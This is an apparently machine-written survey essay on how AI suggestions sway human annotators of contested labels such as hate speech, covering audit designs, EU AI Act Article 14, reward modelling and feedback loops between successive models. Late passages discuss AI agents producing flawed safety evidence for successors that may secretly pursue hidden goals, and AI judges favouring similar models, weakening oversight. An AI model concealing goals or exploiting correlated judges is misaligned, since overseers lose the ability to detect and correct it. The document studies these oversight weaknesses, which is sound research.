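Researchers can count how often an expert reading tumour slides switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that calling a decision biased assumes we know what the unbiased decision would have been.

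One example is a hiring system whose provider counts a result as unfair if any group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A human reviewer sees the figures and approves the list. By the provider's rule, the reviewer has missed an error. But the reviewer may think the process was fair anyway, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. The 80% rule can't show whether the reviewer deferred to the machine or made a considered judgement.

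Models that are similarly accurate on the part of a task with clear answers can still differ on the rest. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four language models sort 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. All four correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule about 93% to 96% of the time. But when naming each comment's main argument, two models produced about 235 themes each, and the others about 160 and 140. An agency that checked only support and opposition would think the models were interchangeable, even though each would give officials a different picture of what the public had argued.

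Agreement between annotators is easier to measure than accuracy, but it doesn't show what they agree on or why. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) test whether an AI can pass as a member of a human panel. They replace one person at a time with the AI and check whether Krippendorff's alpha stays close to the all-human score. The AI they tested passed on film ratings, but they could not establish the same for fact-checking verdicts. This is a sensible check of consistency, but the AI would pass more easily if the panel had already seen its suggestions.

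Agreement can also stay about the same while the majority changes sides, as with the hints in Sun and colleagues' hate speech dataset. If a suggestion raises the share of annotators who call the bus comment hateful from 40% to 58%, the share of pairs who agree falls only from 52% to 51%.

### A ceiling set by expert disagreement

Sometimes agreement with experts is the only standard available. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) uses this standard to test how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody can look up which of two proposals is better, so a model scores a point when it prefers the one an experienced researcher preferred.

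Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by an AI model, from 1 to 5. Four people judged each group of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not joined that person's discussion.

Before the discussions, researchers matched the other pair's preferences 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they matched 68% of the time on judgements they felt strongly confident about, but only 49% of the time across all judgements. Talking to a partner did not generally bring researchers closer to colleagues outside the conversation.

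The final test used 92 comparisons in which a researcher was confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers matched these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model tested, matched them 60% of the time. The human estimate is based on 85 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least nine points. A stricter calculation, using only the 50 comparisons in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%.

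Because experts disagree, a model that judged as well as another expert would score about 77% on this test, and the other 23% couldn't be called mistakes. A model could score higher by always picking the side most experts favour. Suppose each expert independently takes that side with probability r. Two experts then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is 0.77 when r is about 0.87, so this model would score about 87%. To score higher still, it would have to predict how the particular researcher who supplied the label differs from other experts.

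These figures apply only to comparisons that the researchers chose for their clarity. Agreement over the whole collection was near 50%, so a model would have almost no shared judgement to match. The recorded discussions suggest why people disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one person had misread the proposal. In 23%, people had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More careful reading would remove the misreadings, and experiments might settle the factual disagreements, but the different weightings look like the rival rankings in Gallie's account of contested concepts.

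Giving people more time might also raise the ceiling. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

Suppose an AI assistant raised agreement among reviewers from 77% to 90%. It could have produced the same increase by pointing out their misreadings or by teaching them all to rank novelty above feasibility.

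### Four things to measure instead

Even without an answer key, a developer can measure how closely assisted labels match labels made without AI assistance, whether annotators catch planted errors, whether minority positions still appear in the labels, and whether annotators stand by their labels later. Each measure can mislead when used alone.

The most direct test is to compare assisted labels with blind ones. If 40% of a blind group and 58% of an assisted group call the bus comment hateful, the assisted labels have moved 18 percentage points towards the suggestion. But two blind panels of five people would differ by an average of 24 points on this comment by chance alone. The developer can gauge this chance variation by splitting the blind group at random and comparing the halves before attributing a difference to the AI.

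A shift away from the blind labels isn't always harmful, because the blind labels may be less informed. For example, the AI may have pointed out that the writer was quoting someone. To allow for this, the developer can add another group that sees no AI label but gets the same facts and extra time. If 46% of that group say "hateful", the facts and extra time account for 6 of the 18 points, and only the other 12 need a different explanation.

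Outside factors can influence blind labels too. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports a hate speech experiment in which labels changed significantly depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two. The blind and assisted groups therefore need the same layout, or the developer may mistake an effect of the layout for an effect of the AI.

Planted errors test whether annotators are checking at all. The developer labels a comment about library opening hours "hateful", or adds an explanation that quotes words the writer never used, and counts how many annotators object. The developer must also count objections to sound suggestions, because Laux and Ruschemeier warn that efforts against automation bias can make people discount an AI's output too heavily. A reviewer who rejects 90% of planted errors and 40% of sound suggestions is less discerning than one who rejects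 80% of the errors and 5% of the sound suggestions.

This measure requires clear errors, and people may watch for clear errors but still defer to the AI on contested labels. In the MIT experiment with community conversations, AI suggestions greatly changed the labels but had no significant effect on answers to easy check questions. A perfect score on a few items also proves little, because someone who catches all 20 planted errors might still miss up to 14% of such errors in the long run.

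The developer can measure whether minority positions are still represented by calculating how often a panel includes nobody who holds them. In 8% of blind panels of five, nobody will call the bus comment hateful. That rises to 19% if the AI suggests "not hateful" and 30% of annotators adopt its answer.

The reasons behind labels can be lost, as well as the labels themselves. Najera and colleagues also gave their four models a fixed list of 17 categories drawn up by nutrition experts. With this list, no comment received three or four different themes from the four models. They conclude that the list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it.

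Some minority labels are mistakes, however, and losing them improves the dataset. For example, an annotator might have called the comment hateful because they misread it, then corrected the label when the AI helped them notice. The developer should therefore count the minority positions that people still hold after checking their own reasons, as the annotators did in VariErr.

Researchers can test stability after reflection by asking people to relabel the comment some weeks later, without the AI output and with time to consider the case for the other label. People change some answers anyway, so the blind group has to relabel it too. If that group stays at 40% while the assisted group falls from 58% to 43%, most of the shift did not last once the AI's suggestion was removed.

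A stable label may not be independent. People may keep giving the same answer because they are stubborn or because they have absorbed the AI's definition of hatred. Reflection can also introduce new influences, especially if it involves talking to a persuasive colleague.

### Setting up the audit

An audit can collect all four measures from one randomized experiment. As the previous sections explained, the AI's label and its reasons need separate groups, and some people should see the opposite label.

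| Group | Label shown for the bus comment | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | None |
| Informed | None | None, but the same facts and extra time |
| Label only | "Hateful" | None |
| Opposite label only | "Not hateful" | None |
| Label with reasons | "Hateful" | For "hateful" |
| Opposite label with reasons | "Not hateful" | For "not hateful" |
| Reasons only | None | For "hateful" or "not hateful", at random |

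Comparing "label only" with "blind" shows the effect of the label. Comparing "label with reasons" with "label only" shows what the reasons add, and the "reasons only" group shows whether reasons have an effect without a label. A project that can't run all seven groups should keep the blind group and the two groups that see opposite labels.

The developer should assign each person to one group for the whole audit. People who saw explanations for only half of their comments might apply the AI's reading to the other half, which would then no longer be blind. Everyone should also label the same comments, in randomly varied orders. In another experiment that Beck summarises, annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on. If the assisted group started later in the sequence, this change could be mistaken for the AI's influence.

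The groups that see suggestions also see the planted errors. The blind group labels the same comments without suggestions, which shows whether the errors are as clear as the developer assumed.

Showing people false suggestions is somewhat deceptive. The developer can warn everyone in advance that some suggestions are deliberately wrong, but the warning may make people more careful than usual, and the audit would then understate how much they normally defer to suggestions. Labels from the groups that saw altered suggestions should stay out of the training data.

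The developer should compare the full distribution of labels for each comment as well as the majority label. If the share of annotators choosing the suggested label rises from 40% to 48%, the majority label stays the same, but the annotators have still been influenced. Averages over the dataset can hide even large shifts, as the topic totals in the Missouri study might have, so the developer should measure how far each comment's labels moved toward the suggestion for that comment.

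### The arithmetic

If p is the blind share and q the share among people who saw "hateful", the shared-suggestion formula gives an estimated adoption rate of

a = (q − p)/(1 − p).

With p at 0.40 and q at 0.58, a is 0.18/0.60, or 0.3. The numerator is the share of people who changed their answer, and the denominator is the share who could have, since 40% would have said "hateful" anyway. If the informed group's 46% is the better baseline, the estimate falls to 0.12/0.54, or 0.22.

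The number of people needed for the audit depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 40% and 58%, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent judgements per group is

n = (1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (q − p)²,

where m is the average of p and q, here 0.49. This gives about 120 per group. For a gap half as large, it gives about 480.

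With 120 people in each group, such an audit can show that the suggestion influenced people, but it can't estimate the adoption rate, a, precisely. If the shares come out at exactly 40% and 58%, the 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 0.10 to 0.46.

Collecting 120 judgements of a single comment requires 120 people. A developer who wants the average effect over many comments can have each person label several, but one person's labels tend to be similar, so they carry less information than labels from different people. The usual correction multiplies the 120 by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of comments per person and ρ is the correlation between a person's labels. With 20 comments per person and a ρ of 0.05, the developer needs about 234 labels per group, which 12 people can supply. If ρ is 0.2, the developer needs 576 labels per group, which requires 29 people.

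Showing that AI help makes no important difference takes even more data, because failing to find a gap is not evidence that there isn't one. For this kind of question, He and colleagues use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit. A developer would need about 410 independent judgements per group to rule out a shift of ten points in either direction on the bus comment.

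### Learning or deference

An adoption rate of 0.3 includes everyone who switched to the AI's label, whatever their reason. Some may have copied the label, some may have accepted the AI's definition of hatred, and some may have noticed a detail they had missed. The same people later label similar comments without help. The table shows what the audit would find if everyone had switched for the same reason.

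| What people did | Shown "hateful" | Shown "not hateful" | Later, after "hateful" | Later, after "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the label | 58% | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| Adopted the AI's definition | 58% | 28% | 58% | 28% |
| Noticed a detail in the comment | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The figures are invented, and the blind share is 40% in each case. People who copy follow whichever label they see, so the gap between the two suggestion groups equals the adoption rate, here 30 points, whatever the blind share is. But if people notice something in the comment on a second look, both suggestions should move them the same way, because the text is the same. A real audit will probably find a mixture. If the two groups came out at 58% and 52%, for instance, most of the movement from 40% could not have come from the direction of the suggestion.

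Reversing the AI's labels can't show whether people are copying the AI or have accepted its definition, because they would follow its labels either way. Having them label new comments later without the AI can separate the two. People who only copied will have no AI labels to follow, while people who now believe that resenting a group's presence is hatred will still apply that belief. The comments have to be new because people might otherwise remember their earlier answers.

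The reasons people give are a further check. An annotator who switched to "not hateful" and points to the quotation marks has found something anyone can verify. One who repeats the AI's sentence about resentment has probably adopted its definition. Najera and colleagues sort revised labels similarly, by whether the annotator kept the original reading, adopted someone else's, or produced a new one. This evidence is weaker than the other two kinds, because people often misreport how they reached a decision and may borrow a reason after choosing a label. It helps if annotators write down their reasons before seeing the AI's.

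An annotator may have good reason to adopt the AI's definition of hatred, just as a reader may have good reason to change their mind after a good essay. But every annotator has seen the same definition, so their labels are a less reliable guide for a developer who wants to know what the public thinks.

### Comparing the remedies

If the audit finds that people are deferring to the AI, the developer can have them answer before seeing its output, show them several models' readings, or recruit more sceptical reviewers, though there is little evidence that any of these helps.

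The case is strongest for having annotators answer before they see the AI's suggestion, because this always records a blind label. It does not stop them from deferring to the AI afterwards, as the experiment with news excerpts showed, so a developer who keeps only the final answer gains little. First answers can also drift over a long project, so the developer still needs a separate group to label blind from time to time.

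Showing annotators several readings of a comment makes it obvious that it can be read in more than one way. Najera and colleagues tried this on 40 of the comments about food benefits. A human annotator first labelled each comment unaided, then saw every label the four models had proposed, with the model's name and a supporting quotation. The annotator could keep the original label, choose one of the models' labels or write a new one. The revised labels often expressed a framing that none of the models had produced.

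This is encouraging, because a person who was deferring would have chosen from the list. But there was only one annotator, and no comparison group that saw only one model's reading or reread the comments without seeing any model's reading. The researchers had also selected the 40 comments to include many on which the models disagreed. An annotator who can choose only "hateful" or "not hateful" can't invent a third label, although they could still give a new reason. And if all the models share a framing, a longer list of their readings will make that framing look like a consensus.

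The emissions experiment, also part of Beck's dissertation, gives some support for selecting sceptics, because they judged the AI's suggestions more accurately. But Beck did not test a policy of recruiting them. For contested concepts this remedy is the worst of the three, since a panel of sceptics might be less representative of the public, even if it is more independent of the AI.

Testing people for susceptibility to automation bias before hiring them isn't practical yet. Laux and Ruschemeier note that no standard test for it exists, and that psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious social bias predicts behaviour.

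For a contested category, it makes sense to record each annotator's first answer before showing any suggestions, to show more than one reading, and to have a small group label without suggestions throughout the project. This takes more work than showing everyone a suggested label, and will use up some of the time that suggestions save.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, explicitly mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. High-risk systems include some used in employment, education and asylum.

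The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply such systems in a way that helps the people overseeing them remember that they may trust the output automatically or too much, particularly when the systems give information or recommendations for human decisions. The overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. The duties are to be "appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no maximum rate of deference.

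These rules do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Even then, Article 14 would probably not cover a tool that helps annotators label comments for a news site, because the article applies to high-risk systems while they are in use, not to data labelling in general.

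For systems that Article 14 does cover, making people aware of automation bias may achieve little. The Missouri analysts who had read a warning about anchoring agreed with the AI's labels almost as often as those who had not. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty to raise awareness as a duty to give notice, and argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias. They also point out that the organisation using the system controls many of the causes, such as workload and time pressure, while Article 14 places the duty on the provider.

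Proving a breach would be difficult because a single decision rarely shows that someone deferred, and recreating the working conditions afterwards for an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the records and look for signs of inattention in the time each decision took. But timing may not help much, since people in the emissions experiment spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones. An organisation that had run a blind group from the start would have better evidence, which it could also use to defend itself.

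Article 14 has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checking prevents the two people from influencing each other, but it doesn't make either of them independent of the AI. If each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. If the same AI output misleads both, the figure could be as high as 30%.

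Technical standards could define effective oversight more precisely, and Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to current research on automation bias. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerned quality management.

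## Turning divided labels into a training signal

Suppose the audit finds that 40% of people call the bus comment hateful when they label it blind, and 58% do after seeing an AI's suggestion. An 18-point error would be embarrassing in an opinion poll, but either result would still show that the town was divided. A chatbot trained in the usual way could answer "not hateful" almost every time if trained on the blind labels, and "hateful" almost every time if trained on the assisted ones.

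### How a split vote becomes a score

A reward model learns from comparisons between replies. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the bus comment is hateful, and the ten annotators choose between a reply that says it is and one that says it isn't. Each annotator picks the reply that matches their own label, so six prefer "not hateful".

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every reply a score, r. The probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B is

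P = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Only the gap between the two scores matters, and it equals ln(P/(1 − P)). An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90/10 split gives ln 9, or 2.197. The annotators' 60/40 split gives ln 1.5, or 0.405.

Two different groups could produce that 0.405. All ten annotators might lean slightly towards "not hateful", each choosing it six times out of ten. Or six might be certain that the comment is acceptable and four equally certain that it is not. The formula describes the first group, in which everyone shares one underlying score and chooses with some noise. If the developer has pooled the comparisons without recording who made them, the data cannot distinguish the two groups. Real reward models may hide disagreement further. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that models with a single score gave similar rewards whether annotators had largely agreed or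 were divided.

### From a small gap to a fixed answer

The developer next adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn high scores. If the chatbot were trained only to maximise reward, even a tiny majority would decide every reply. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51/49 split, after which such a chatbot would always give the majority's answer.

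Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number, β, multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best balance between reward and penalty has an exact form, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) calls an exponential tilt. Each reply's new probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β). For two replies, this means

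new odds = starting odds × (preference odds)^(1/β).

With β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both replies equally often, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the trained chatbot answers "not hateful" 98% of the time. The assisted labels give odds of 0.58/0.42 in favour of "hateful", which become about 25 to 1, so the chatbot answers "hateful" 96% of the time. The table also includes the audit's informed group, which saw the facts but no AI label.

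| Share of annotators preferring "hateful" | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (blind) | 40% | 31% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 46% (informed) | 46% | 42% | 17% | 4% |
| 58% (assisted) | 58% | 66% | 96% | 99.8% |

The result also depends on the starting model. If it had answered "hateful" 99% of the time, training on the blind labels would lower that only to 63%, and the chatbot would still usually give the minority's answer. Such lopsided starting models may be common. Xiao and colleagues found that theirs often gave nearly all the probability to one of two replies, and they suspect this is partly because the replies differ in length, since longer replies are less probable.

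These figures describe the end point of training, and developers often stop before reaching it. A reward model also learns from many similar comments, so ten votes on one comment would rarely decide the answer alone. But if a suggestion shifted labels in the same direction across a whole dataset, the shift would not average out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar qualitative conclusion for training with pass-or-fail rewards, where a weak penalty leads a model to concentrate on a few outputs.

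Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the ideal chatbot reproduces the reward model's 60/40 split. Their first version made one small model produce near-gibberish, so they applied the new term only to natural-looking text. By their own measure, the revised version brought two small models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard training did.

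*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) also aims to match a population's spread of answers. This makes sense for a model that predicts survey results, but it is odd for moderation, because a website would hide the bus comment on four visits out of ten. A chatbot user would get one firm answer, with no hint that the next user might get the opposite.

### What the Borda count leaves out

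With only two replies, the reward model ranks them as the majority does, but with three or more it may not. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count when the data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as who they are. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that annotators compare every pair of replies equally often.

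The result changes little if the bus example has a third reply, a rambling one that reaches no conclusion and that everybody honestly thinks is the worst of the three. "Not hateful" beats "hateful" with 60% of people and beats the rambling reply with everyone, for an average of 80%. "Hateful" beats "not hateful" with 40% of people and also beats the rambling reply with everyone, for an average of 70%, so "not hateful" wins.

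Suppose the 40% who dissent pretend to prefer the rambling reply to "not hateful". The average for "not hateful" drops to 60%, while "hateful" stays at 70% and wins, even though 60% of people still prefer "not hateful" in a direct comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. The example also shows that including different bad replies in the comparisons can change which good reply wins.

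The Borda count also leaves out how much people care. In the researchers' example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on university applications, and asks its customers whether they want to hear about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and would rather read something else. If the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and −1 point to each of the others, because it wastes their time, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of the votes go against including it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

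Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons don't, in general, contain enough information to recover the ranking by average benefit, so a better algorithm can't fix this with comparisons alone. They also proved that the ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average benefit when the hidden differences affect every reply in the same random way. That condition is plausible when the differences come from careless clicking, but implausible for a contested concept, because the same people repeatedly object to the same kind of reply.

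Ignoring how strongly annotators feel sometimes prevents a small minority from controlling the labels. If a few annotators regarded any criticism of immigration policy as an atrocity, a rule based on average benefit might let them decide every case.

### Choosing how to combine the votes

A developer who dislikes the default can choose another rule, but no rule helps if the annotators had no real view. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask how far labels express preferences before deciding how to aggregate them. The table shows how each rule might handle the bus comment once the developer has settled that question.

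| Rule | Possible result for the bus comment | Decision somebody has to make |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | "Not hateful" | Who the annotators are |
| Distributional reward | Prefer a reply that few people strongly reject | How much weight strong objections get |
| Chosen jury | Depends on the jury | Who gets a seat |
| Separate group models | Different answers for different groups | Which groups count, and which answer to use |
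| Abstain or escalate | Describe the dispute, or send it to a moderator | How much disagreement is too much |
| Written rule | Whatever the rule implies | Who writes and adopts the rule |

A majority label is familiar, easy to compute and easy to explain, and the developer doesn't have to store anyone's identity. The objection is that when the same people are outnumbered on comment after comment, the trained system never reflects their view.

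Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared majority voting with keeping every rating. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate chatbot replies on gender-related topics, and people who rated the same reply disagreed in 85% of cases. Models trained on all the ratings reduced toxicity by about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since keeping every rating gave up to 5,475 toxicity ratings, while majority voting gave at most 1,761 labels, one for each reply. A less toxic model also doesn't necessarily represent the minority better.

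**Distributional reward.** A reward model can predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. Its predictions spread out more on the combined data, a sign that it lacked information that affected the labels. They then scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, so that a reply had to avoid being terrible by either standard. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Their best model did so 32% of the time without the cautious scoring and 13% with it. The cautious version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

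For the bus comment, cautious scoring might favour a reply that describes both readings, since neither side would find it outrageous. But a rule that uses only the bottom 1% gives great power to a tiny group of people, who may have misread the question.

The range is also hard to learn from comparisons. If the scores follow bell curves, a 60/40 split fits a gap of 0.25 with a spread of 1 just as well as a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse quality ratings to resolve this ambiguity. A bell curve also can't represent two opposed camps, because it has only one peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a more flexible reward model that produced several peaks more often for replies that divided people more. A developer could use those peaks to detect opposed camps, but not to decide which camp should prevail.

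*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets an operator choose explicitly whose judgments count. The system learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. The operator specifies a jury, such as six immigrants and six other residents, and the system draws 100 such juries from the annotators in the dataset, predicts their votes and reports the median result. The jurors don't deliberate, and nobody asks them about the new comment.

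The researchers asked moderators of online communities to put together juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators chose much more diverse groups than the original dataset contained, and their 16 juries reversed an average of 14% of a standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to involve comments that annotators disagreed about. Because the standard classifier was also a different kind of model, some of the reversals may have had little to do with who was on the jury.

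Suppose 60% of immigrants and 20% of other residents would call the bus comment hateful. On a jury of twelve with three immigrants, the expected vote for "hateful" is 30%. It rises to 50% with nine immigrants and passes 50% with ten. Someone has to defend the jury's composition, and in the moderators' experiment that was the tool's operator. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could pack a jury with racists, or that a company could use the jury to evade blame. They propose publishing the composition and letting affected people challenge it. This is an advantage over majority voting, where the annotators also act as a jury but the developer may have recruited them without thinking about its composition.

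**Separate models for groups.** A developer can train one model per community and let a main model draw on them, as *Modular Pluralism* (2024) proposes. This keeps a small group's view available even when it would lose a vote. To produce one overall distribution of answers, somebody assigns each community a weight, such as its share of the population. But people within a group often disagree too. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on feedback from men and women, liberals and conservatives, and Black and White participants. They found a lot of disagreement inside each group (alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity), and their models differed by 3 to 5 percentage points on the measures they compared. A user might reasonably resent being assigned to one group's model.

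Many such methods also require a record of who gave each label. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) tries to avoid this by learning from anonymized feedback.

**Abstaining or escalating.** The chatbot could explain why people disagree, and the website could pass the comment to a human moderator. *Diverging Preferences* found that distributional reward models were good at flagging divisive replies, so a system could automate some of this. Declining to rule also addresses the concern in *Hidden Consensus* (2026) that methods designed to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

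A website that does nothing, though, has still decided to leave the comment up. The moderator who receives the comment has no more access to a correct answer than the annotators had. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking suspicious agreement among AI judges against evidence, which suits factual claims but would not settle what counts as hatred. AI help can also prevent escalation. Suppose the website escalates any comment that at least 30% of annotators call hateful. If the AI suggests "not hateful" and 30% of annotators adopt its answer, the share for the bus comment falls from 40% to 28%, so the website no longer sends it to a moderator.

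The last option is to adopt **a written rule**, such as the exemption for complaints about numbers, instead of counting votes on each comment. Annotators then extend the rule, in Coyne's sense, to new cases. The sharpening effect of training becomes useful here, because if nine in ten annotators agree on how the rule applies, the developer wants a chatbot that follows it almost every time.

Ali and colleagues criticise Constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles in advance, for bypassing disagreement and possibly enforcing a narrow set of values. This objection is strongest when a few employees write the principles. A stated procedure can partly answer it by specifying who may propose a rule, who votes, how large a majority is needed and when the rule will be reviewed. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes one candidate, Moral Graph Elicitation, in which an AI-assisted interview draws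 out participants' values and reconciles them into a target that the participants endorse. An AI conducting the interviews might influence the values it records, much as GPT-4's list of topics influenced the policy specialists who started from it.

A rule also needs interpreting. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge tended to make mistakes in the same places when applying written marking criteria. Possible causes include overly literal reading and unwritten conventions.

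A vote on the rule might also split 60 to 40, but the losing minority would know what the rule was and could argue for changing it at the next review. A website that must either hide or keep each comment probably does best with a written rule, using blind labels to inform the people who adopt it. A chatbot has more options because it can describe the disagreement.

### When a model shapes the labels that train its successor

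All these rules take the labels as given. When an AI system helps produce the labels, the next system trained on them can learn the first system's interpretation and repeat it to annotators as advice.

In the bus example, the first assistant suggests "hateful" and explains that resenting a group's presence is a form of hatred. The share of annotators choosing "hateful" rises from 40% to 58%, and the developer trains a new chatbot that gives this answer 96% of the time. The developer then uses the new chatbot as the assistant and shows every annotator its usual answer. In a fresh group, 40% would have chosen "hateful" unaided, but 58% choose it after seeing the suggestion, and a third chatbot trained on their labels behaves like the second.

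If the first assistant had suggested "not hateful", with the same 30% adopting its answer, the share of "hateful" labels would have been 28%. Every later model would then call the comment hateful in fewer than one reply in 10,000. Public opinion is the same in both cases, but the first suggestion determines which outcome the developer gets, and either outcome can persist indefinitely.

Testing the new chatbot against the assisted labels won't reveal the problem, for the same reason that GPT-4's score rose in the MIT experiment. If it were tested against blind labels instead, the chatbot would get the bus comment wrong.

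Blind labels from people who have worked with the assistant can also drift far enough toward its definition to hide the problem. If a tenth of those who don't yet accept the definition come to accept it in each round, the share of their blind labels that follow it rises from 40% to 46% and then to 51%.

Training can also change the explanations that annotators see. If they reward replies whose explanations convince them, training produces more explanations of that kind, whether or not they help anyone think. Bowkis and colleagues describe a more serious version of this problem in AI safety research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mainly ones they miss.

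They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. In their example, an agent writes ten papers that all suggest its successor isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten independent papers would be strong evidence, but if all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how such agents behave, they could all be wrong. In many sciences later experiments would expose the mistake, but in AI safety the developer might already have deployed the dangerous system by then.

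Bowkis and colleagues call assessing the successor's safety a "fuzzy" task, one on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The question still has an answer, because the successor either is or isn't pursuing hidden goals. There may be no such fact about the bus comment for anyone to discover later. In that case, the only correction from outside the loop would come from people who had not seen the AI's answer.

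### When a different model helps

An obvious precaution is to use one company's model as the assistant and train or test another company's. This removes the most direct form of the loop and reduces a known bias in grading. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. A Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

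The same researchers found that a model learned more from another model's labels when the two tended to make different mistakes. This was a correlation over 12 pairs of models on tasks with known answers, and it weakened considerably once they controlled for the difference in accuracy. It still fits the common-sense view that a second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who knows different things.

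However, models from different companies are often similar. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Both groups of researchers found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

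The audit's correction for correlated labels also turns this similarity into a number of independent opinions. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on inference questions that 100 people had each labelled. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 91% of the time, although nine independent judges of their quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Better voting methods recovered little of the difference.

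Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an even higher correlation, 0.56, among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Together the three were worth 1.4 independent judges, although they came from three companies and each was right over 90% of the time. Adding smaller open models to a panel of leading ones roughly doubled the number of independent opinions, because the two kinds of model shared few errors. But on the main test, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

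These studies often count a departure from a human label as an "error". Kohli's questions came from the same kind of inference task as VariErr, where annotators stood by many conflicting labels. When nine models unanimously reject the human majority's answer, they may have made the same mistake or share a defensible interpretation. Either way, if a second model has learned the first one's interpretation of a contested concept, using it as a check won't reveal the alternatives.

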